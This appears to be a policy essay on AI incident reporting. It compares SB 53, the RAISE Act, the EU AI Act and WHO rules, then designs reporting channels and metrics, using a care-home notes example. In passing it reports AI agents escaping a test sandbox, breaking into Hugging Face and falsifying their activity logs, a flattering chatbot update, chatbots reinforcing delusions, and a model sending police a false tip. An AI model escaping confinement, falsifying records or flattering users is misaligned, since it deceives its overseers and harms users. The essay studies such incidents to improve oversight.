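|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update that flattered users | Probably not, unless it seriously harmed someone's health | No | No |
| Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots | Possibly, one case at a time | No | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed | No, according to California officials | Yes |
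| Visa applications from a test | No | Probably not | Probably |

None of the four incidents clearly triggers a legal duty to report. The federal definition fits the breach and the visa applications better, but reporting under it is voluntary. It is also meant for agents that overstep their instructions, which a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions does not do.

The EU definition comes closest to covering the delusions because it includes serious harm to health and allows for indirect causes. The company would still need to learn that a user had become seriously ill and have reason to connect the illness with its product. The clinical evidence shows that even a psychiatrist who has read the conversations often finds that connection hard to establish.

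The state definition could miss this kind of harm at almost any scale. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a separate series of conversations. The total would exceed 50 deaths, but the law counts deaths from a single incident, and these would be 60 incidents. The law also covers only certain listed ways of contributing to deaths, and encouraging a despairing user is not one of them. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one model's harm to many people is one incident or many, and the answer has direct legal consequences.

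### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's law

On August 10, 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so the only category that could apply was a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions in July and found all of them open to argument.

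The law's first condition is the use of deceptive techniques against the developer. In July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later in August, after the hearing, the evaluator METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition much easier to meet.

Lawyers can also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

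The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Requiring all three of these conditions makes the trigger very insensitive. Suppose a company's lawyers think each condition has a 60% chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that all three are met is then 0.6³, or about 22%. WHO's test for unusual disease events has four questions, and a country must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. If each answer had the same 60% chance of being yes, again independently, the chance of having to notify would be about 82%.

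WHO's questions can also be answered without a diagnosis, but California's conditions can require the results of an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't demand information beforehand that the report is supposed to produce. The log findings support this objection because they came out about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, well past the 15-day deadline.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether it had to. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which shows that even a poor report can prompt regulators to act. California's narrow reporting law did not prevent the state's attorney general from also announcing an investigation once the breach was public.

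California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may well contain few or no incidents, since Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of such an incident. A count of zero would be little evidence of safety. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

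A spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires a state department to recommend changes to some definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "critical safety incident". OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

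### Narrow triggers and broad ones

California's emergency office defends the narrow trigger by saying that SB 53 was never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. There are reasonable arguments for this position. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, so it needs to know what it must report. A broad trigger also means more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. Reports can also be sensitive because a candid account of what failed could help an attacker, and Hoefer points out that it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

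A narrow reporting trigger can still be unclear, which weakens the argument from legal certainty. Lawyers can argue for weeks about whether a model was deceptive and whether it demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk. A trigger such as "an AI agent entered another organisation's computer system without permission" would cover many more events and would usually be easier to apply.

The work of reading reports depends mostly on who files them. If 20 developers each filed 50 short reports a year, an official spending half an hour on each would need 500 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. The public could file far more. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users filed a report each week, 8,000 reports would arrive weekly, and reading them at ten minutes each would occupy 33 people full time. A broad reporting duty on companies therefore looks manageable, while a broad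 public channel needs a budget for triage.

Confidentiality makes harms harder to detect. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the annual summary will be anonymous and aggregated. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to the state's emergency office, Anthropic might have had no reason to search, and its own break-ins could have stayed hidden for longer.

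The best argument for a broad trigger is that a narrow one mostly produces reports of incidents officials would learn about anyway, such as an AI system killing 50 people. Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms look insignificant one at a time and become severe only in aggregate. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a short notice for anything unexpected or any sign of a safety failure, and detailed disclosure only for the gravest events. They would also let companies submit some information periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form. Their proposal seems sensible, and it resembles WHO's preference for an incomplete report within hours over a complete one a week later.

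### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose AI agent did something.
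5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would probably have covered both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. Better attribution would have helped the staff of PyPI, who removed a harmful software package without learning which company's model had published it. The brief also notes that EU law does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another, so notifying the AI Office would not necessarily have helped anyone else. None of the seven recommendations gives users, relatives or doctors a way to report harms, though they were the people who noticed the delusions.

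Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, are more concerned about who has to report. In their October 2026 memo on the RAISE Act, they argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for the risk of AI agents, which depends on how independently they act, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

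The state laws also leave a gap for models that anyone can download. If a clinic runs one on its own computers and it gives patients dangerous advice, the developer has no logs of the conversations and may never hear about them. The clinic has no duty under these laws because it is not a frontier developer. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover every company that supplies or deploys a model. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way yet to minimise this. A duty to submit a model's own account of an incident would be of little use without independent records.

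They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, common standards for reports, and rules on conflicts of interest. These suggestions are sound, but extending the duties to every business that deploys an agent would greatly increase the number of reports. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools.

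### A duty to report and a duty to look

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but according to Hoefer the company didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves at most 12 days, while in this case detection alone took about two months. A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they have fewer to report if they don't look.

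The post-market monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU AI Act addresses this more directly. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and the duty applies even if no serious incident has occurred. A supplier could therefore use this monitoring to look for harms it hadn't foreseen, for example by asking hospital staff what had surprised them about a diagnostic tool.

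Such monitoring could also reveal harms that nobody can report. An applicant can't tell that a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes, but the supplier could find out by comparing decisions across postcodes. If the pattern were unlawful discrimination, it could count as a serious incident under Article 73.

Article 72 does not guarantee an open search, though. It is meant to check that a system still complies with the Act, and a supplier might try to satisfy it with a few accuracy figures. It also covers only high-risk systems, and general-purpose chatbots usually don't fall into that category. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents, but they could comply by looking only for harms already in the definition of a serious incident.

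## Ways to combine metrics with open reporting channels

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to collect monitoring data but does not specify how to analyse it, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out. Several researchers have published designs for incident reporting that could fill part of this gap, and a hypothetical harm makes them easier to compare.

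Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that tidies up notes, and many care homes use it for end-of-shift notes. One night a carer types, "Refused dinner again, crying, says her chest feels tight." The assistant turns this into "Had a light appetite and was a little emotional." The next shift reads the tidy version and doesn't call a doctor. The assistant hasn't made anything up or given dangerous advice, and the company has no metric for lost urgency.

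### What published designs would do with the care notes

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 fields for incident reports, chosen from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the reporter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

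The description is open text and the list of harm types ends with "other (specify)", so the carer could report the note without finding a matching category. The mandatory fields are a bigger obstacle. A resident's daughter may never have seen the original note and have no supporting material, and a carer afraid of losing their job may not want to give their details. A form for the public would work better if only the description were mandatory.

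In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a template for mandatory reports. Its seven harm types resemble the OECD's but do not include "other". They suggest adding a written description to the categories, which would largely make up for that omission. For the public, they suggest a shorter form covering what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances. The daughter could fill that in without classifying anything, if she knew the home used an AI system.

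A flaw is a condition of the system rather than an event, so outside researchers can sometimes report one before it causes an incident. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports for AI models, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to send each report to every company affected. A researcher could have reported the missing chest pain before any care home used the assistant, but only if they had thought to test it on medical notes.

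*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries. One of its suggestions is to set up separate channels for different groups, because no group sees everything. In our example, the carer knows what they typed, the daughter knows that nobody called a doctor, and the company may have both versions of the note.

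Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting mandatory reporting with a narrow set of severe events, keeping reporting voluntary for everything else, and revising the criteria regularly. The care notes would probably arrive through the voluntary channel, and officials might later add them to the mandatory list. This keeps the workload down, but the voluntary channel then has to find most of the novel harms and needs enough staff to do it.

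*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that adverse event reporting can identify new sources of risk without regulators having to specify the harms beforehand. The history of drug reporting supports this, but only where the form lets people describe unfamiliar problems and somebody reads what they write.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The best-known system built around written accounts is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which dates from 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. Anyone can report an actual or potential safety problem, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

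An analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that experts then add codes that make the report searchable, and the database keeps the reporter's original account alongside them. Reporters therefore describe what happened and leave the classification to the experts. This would suit the carer, because even if the experts had no code for a note that lost its urgency, someone could still find the carer's account later.

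According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, the system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million reports in total and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Several reports can contribute to one alert, and many others are useful for research, so this ratio is not a positive predictive value. The database is a collection of signals, because NASA doesn't verify the reports and instead passes warnings to organisations that can investigate.

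Wei and Heim describe a less successful railway version of the aviation reporting system. NASA runs both, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined the railway system, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent operator is evidently not enough to get companies to take part. AI developers might be equally reluctant, since they compete intensely and already share little about their models. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

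### From three complaints to a metric

A combined process could take the story-based approach from aviation and add the verification and counting that public health agencies do.

The company first needs to offer several ways to report. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A button inside the assistant would therefore probably bring in the most reports. But residents and their families don't use the assistant, so the company also needs a public form and a phone number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could also file incident reports themselves. This could reveal events that no person saw, although staff would need to check an agent's account against other records.

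Every route should have one required question, "What happened?", and an optional space for contact details. Suppose three reports arrive in a month:

- The carer presses the button and writes, "It made my note sound fine."
- The daughter writes on the public form, "Nobody told us Mum was ill."
- A doctor phones to complain that handover notes at another home have become useless.

If a different team handles each route, each team sees only one odd complaint and may well ignore it. All three complaints should go into one queue for one team to triage. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works a little like this. It gives the public a single contact point for pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each report to the right agency. In our example, someone notices that all three reports concern care homes and calls the daughter, who finds out that the home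 uses the assistant.

The company then verifies the three cases by retrieving the original and rewritten notes, with the care homes' permission. In two of them the assistant removed a warning sign, so the company counts these as events. In the third the carer had never mentioned any illness, so the assistant wasn't at fault and the signal was false. The company still has to ask the homes what happened to the residents, because its logs contain only the notes.

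This works only if the logs exist. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping technical context, such as changes to a system's permissions, together with records of design decisions and safeguards. The company would also need to know which version of the assistant wrote each care note. GovAI wants the rules to specify what developers must keep.

Staff can then provisionally define a case as a rewritten care note that leaves out or weakens a sign of illness, injury or distress in the original. They should test this definition, like any pattern first noticed in the data, on notes written after that day.

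Reviewers compare 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of later notes and find that 30 (1.5%) meet the definition, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 2.1%. Care homes put 400,000 notes a week through the assistant, so about 6,000 a week probably lose a warning sign. Most of these will have hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The company should therefore count altered notes separately from injured residents.

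The exposure here is the number of notes rewritten. The number of customers would be a poor denominator because one customer might be a single home and another a chain of 200 homes.

Suppose the company changes the assistant so that it keeps symptoms in the carer's own words. A new sample of 2,000 contains three bad notes, or 0.15%. The number of bad notes has fallen from about 6,000 a week to 1,200, even though use has doubled to 800,000 notes a week. But a newspaper story has raised complaints from three a month to 40, so anyone looking only at complaints would think the problem had become 13 times worse. The company needs the sample to tell whether it has fixed a problem that it needed complaints to discover.

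### When to revise or retire the metric

The first definition will probably be too narrow. Some carers might write in Tagalog and have the assistant translate their notes, and the translations might lose urgency in the same way. A definition that covers only rewriting would exclude these cases.

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a question may be too specific if a search finds many cases that match part of it but few that match all of it. The triage team could apply this rule by keeping a list of verified reports that almost met the definition and reviewing it every three months. Gailmard and colleagues cite California's data breach law as a legal precedent for broadening a definition. Lawmakers have amended it several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

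When a company changes its definition of a harm, its new figures can't be compared directly with its old ones, and a wider definition can be mistaken for a rise in harm. To avoid this, the company should apply the new definition to the old samples as well, which it can do only if it has kept them.

A change in the product can also make a metric useless. If the assistant starts writing notes directly from recorded speech, reviewers have no typed original to compare them with and have to listen to the recording instead. The metric would also become less informative if the company trained the assistant to score well on it, as happened with the user ratings behind OpenAI's flattering update. A set of notes that the developers have never seen would be a better test.

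A metric should stay in use after a clean result, because zero bad notes in a sample of 2,000 is still compatible with a rate of 0.15%, or 1,200 bad notes a week. After 26 clean weekly samples, the upper limit falls to about 0.006%, or 46 a week, and the company could reasonably check once a quarter instead. It can stop checking when it withdraws the feature, but it should keep the metric's definition and the old reports in case another product has the same fault.

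### Thirty staff, or nine

Suppose 600 signals arrive each week, 5% are real, and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all takes 1,200 hours, or about 30 full-time staff before allowing for holidays. This finds 30 events, or one for every 40 hours of work.

An AI screener could reduce this workload a lot. If it passed 90% of the real signals and discarded 80% of the false ones, 27 real signals and 114 false ones would remain. Checking those 141 would take 282 hours, or seven staff, and the positive predictive value would rise from 5% to 19%.

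The screener discards three of the 30 real signals each week, and its overall sensitivity doesn't show which kinds of harm those three describe. Suppose 28 of the 30 describe familiar harms and two describe unfamiliar ones. If the screener passes 95% of the familiar signals and only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall sensitivity is still 90%, even though it discards most of the signals the company opened the channel to find.

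This could easily happen if the screener was trained on reports that staff confirmed in the past. It might discard "Nobody told us Mum was ill" because the message doesn't mention AI. It is also likely to discard reports in less common languages, reports from people who sound confused, and accounts of small changes over many months.

One remedy is to have a person read everything the screener discards, which is much quicker than checking it. At five minutes each, the 459 discarded signals take 38 hours a week. Suppose the reader picks out 20 for a full check and recognises half of the real ones:

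| | Check everything | AI screener only | AI screener and a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals fully checked per week | 600 | 141 | 161 |
| Hours per week | 1,200 | 282 | 360 |
| Full-time staff | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Familiar harms found | 28 | 26.6 | 27.3 |
| Unfamiliar harms found | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The two extra staff triple the number of unfamiliar harms found. Increasing the staff from nine to 30 would find another 1.5 events a week, each requiring 560 additional staff hours. That much work might be justified to find deaths, but hardly to find damaged spreadsheets.

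These error rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. It could fully check 50 randomly chosen discards a week, which would take 100 hours and find a missed event about once every three weeks. That is a lot of work for each harm found, but after a few months the company would have a fair idea of how many the screener misses.

### Testing the channel

A company can also test its channel with planted reports. A supervisor writes realistic reports of invented harms, sends them in by different routes and records how far each one gets. If 18 of 20 reach verification, that is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as low as 72%. The planted reports should include several languages and some harms that fit no category. The supervisor should withdraw each one once it reaches verification, to save staff time, and remove it from the totals.

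Planted reports test what happens after someone writes in, so they can't show how many people never report a harm. They also describe harms that someone has already imagined, which are likely to be less strange than unforeseen ones. Old complaints about harms that people have since recognised would be more realistic. The early messages about chatbots and delusions are an obvious choice, although staff and AI screeners may now find them easy to recognise.

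Comparing sources gives a rough idea of how many cases a reporting channel misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% from other sources, so their reports were useful even when they repeated known cases. For the care notes, suppose the company has 40 verified cases, care inspectors have 25, and 10 are on both lists. Capture-recapture would give an estimate of about 100 cases in total, of which 45 are on neither list. That estimate is probably too low, because the same families tend to complain to both the company and the inspectors.

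Until recently, people who ran event-based surveillance had no comprehensive framework for evaluating it. Africa CDC and the US CDC have since developed one, which *An indicator framework for the monitoring and evaluation of event-based surveillance systems* (2024) describes. It has five types of measure, which an AI company could adapt like this:

| Type of measure | Possible measure for an AI reporting channel |
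|---|---|
| Input | Hours of trained staff time, and languages they can read |
| Activity | Share of reports that get triage within one day |
| Output | Number of signals verified, and share that prove real |
| Outcome | Days from the start of a harm to its detection |
| Impact | Number of people a repair or warning protected |

The first three are much easier to measure than the last two, so a company might report only the first three. That would be a problem because a team can read every message within a day and still miss every novel harm.

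The 7-1-7 target, which health agencies use for outbreaks, focuses on results. Agencies should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete the first response within seven days of notification. By this standard, OpenAI would have met the detection and response deadlines for its flattering update, while Anthropic would have missed the detection and notification deadlines for the visa applications from its tests.

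A seven-day detection target is hard to meet for AI harms that develop slowly, and nobody may know when they began. Sidhu and colleagues note that reports could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. A company that detects a harm late should still record its best estimate of when the harm began, because otherwise its detection will look faster than it was.

### Who should run it

Developers have good reasons to run the reporting channel themselves. Users already go to them first, and developers hold the logs and can fix the product the same day. But developers also have reasons to dismiss the reports they receive.

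Wei and Heim give examples from other industries. Some car makers denied that defects existed when regulators investigated, and one later recalled cars for the fault it had denied. When state laws exempted encrypted data from breach notifications, companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

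An independent body is more likely to follow up an embarrassing report, but it can't check conversations it has no access to. Regulators also have a conflict of interest, because many reports of harm can make them look ineffective. Wei and Heim also found that few systems work well both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, since people who expect a fine tend not to volunteer information. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

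A reasonable compromise would be for developers to collect reports and for an independent body to receive a copy of each one immediately, before anyone at the company has sorted it. That body could plant test reports, look for the same problem at several companies, and ask for logs when a company's explanation seemed weak. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Dixon and Frase's template, recommends that an independent agency investigate anything unclear when a report first arrives.

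Medicine offers some evidence that outsiders help detect harms. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership in which academics and drug regulators investigated individual cases. They found reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and ordinary reporting had missed.

### Public reports and protected reporters

Publishing reports lets other companies check their own products, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But people may keep quiet if their names could become public, and so may companies if a report could end up in court.

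Aviation safety programs publish incident reports without identifying the reporter. A public entry about an AI incident could likewise explain that an assistant had removed symptoms from a care home's handover notes, without naming the carer or the home. Other companies could then test their own assistants for the same fault within days. Details of security weaknesses should be withheld until the weaknesses are fixed.

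Confidential reporting usually seems better than fully anonymous reporting, because staff can ask the reporter follow-up questions. Some people will report only anonymously, though, and their reports are still useful because the company can check its own records for the pattern they describe.

Legal protection probably encourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. The survey measured what physicians expected to do, so it may overstate the effect.

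Protection for reporters can also go too far. The FAA waives penalties only for accidental violations, and only if the reporter has not been found in violation in the previous five years. NASA warns that neither the waiver nor NASA's promise of confidentiality covers accidents or crimes, and it forwards such reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

As a starting point for AI, these limits suggest that a carer or an engineer who promptly reports a mistake should not lose their job or pay a fine for it. A safe harbour for a whole company is harder to justify, because the company also controls the evidence. Gailmard and colleagues would withhold it in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. In any case, the injured resident should keep the right to sue, and the company should have to preserve its logs. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep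 fewer records, which would make verification much harder.

### False reports, privacy and manipulation

Aviation shows that an open channel can handle a large volume of reports. NASA's analysts read about 2,300 a week, nearly four times as many as in the staffing example. But they don't verify the reports, and many come from trained professionals who know what a safety problem looks like. A chatbot company would receive many more unhelpful reports and should expect to spend more on triage for each useful one. Gailmard and colleagues think that overly broad criteria could overwhelm an agency with poor reports, and Wei and Heim worry that ordinary product complaints could do the same.

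When many similar reports arrive at once, staff do not always need to check every one. If 1,000 arrive after a viral post and each takes two hours to check, staff could check 29 chosen at random, which would take 58 hours instead of 2,000. If at least 10% of the reports were real, this sample would have at least a 95% chance of including one. Staff should first skim all the reports in case one describes something different from the rest.

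Privacy is a more serious objection. The care notes contain medical details about residents who never agreed to let an AI company read them. Measuring the rate requires thousands of notes, whereas checking a complaint usually requires only a few. Removing names gives limited protection, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Each home could instead compare its own original notes with the rewrites and send the company only the totals. The homes would need training to apply the definition in the same way, and the company should compare their results on a shared set of invented notes.

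Somebody could also file misleading reports to damage a competitor or support a lawsuit. The company can check its logs to see whether a reported conversation took place, but this helps less when a person deliberately steers a chatbot into a bad answer and then reports it, since that conversation is real. Staff would have to read what came before the answer and check whether unconnected users had the same experience. Manipulated reports would have little effect on the care-note metric, because it comes from a random sample of notes and doesn't depend on who complains.
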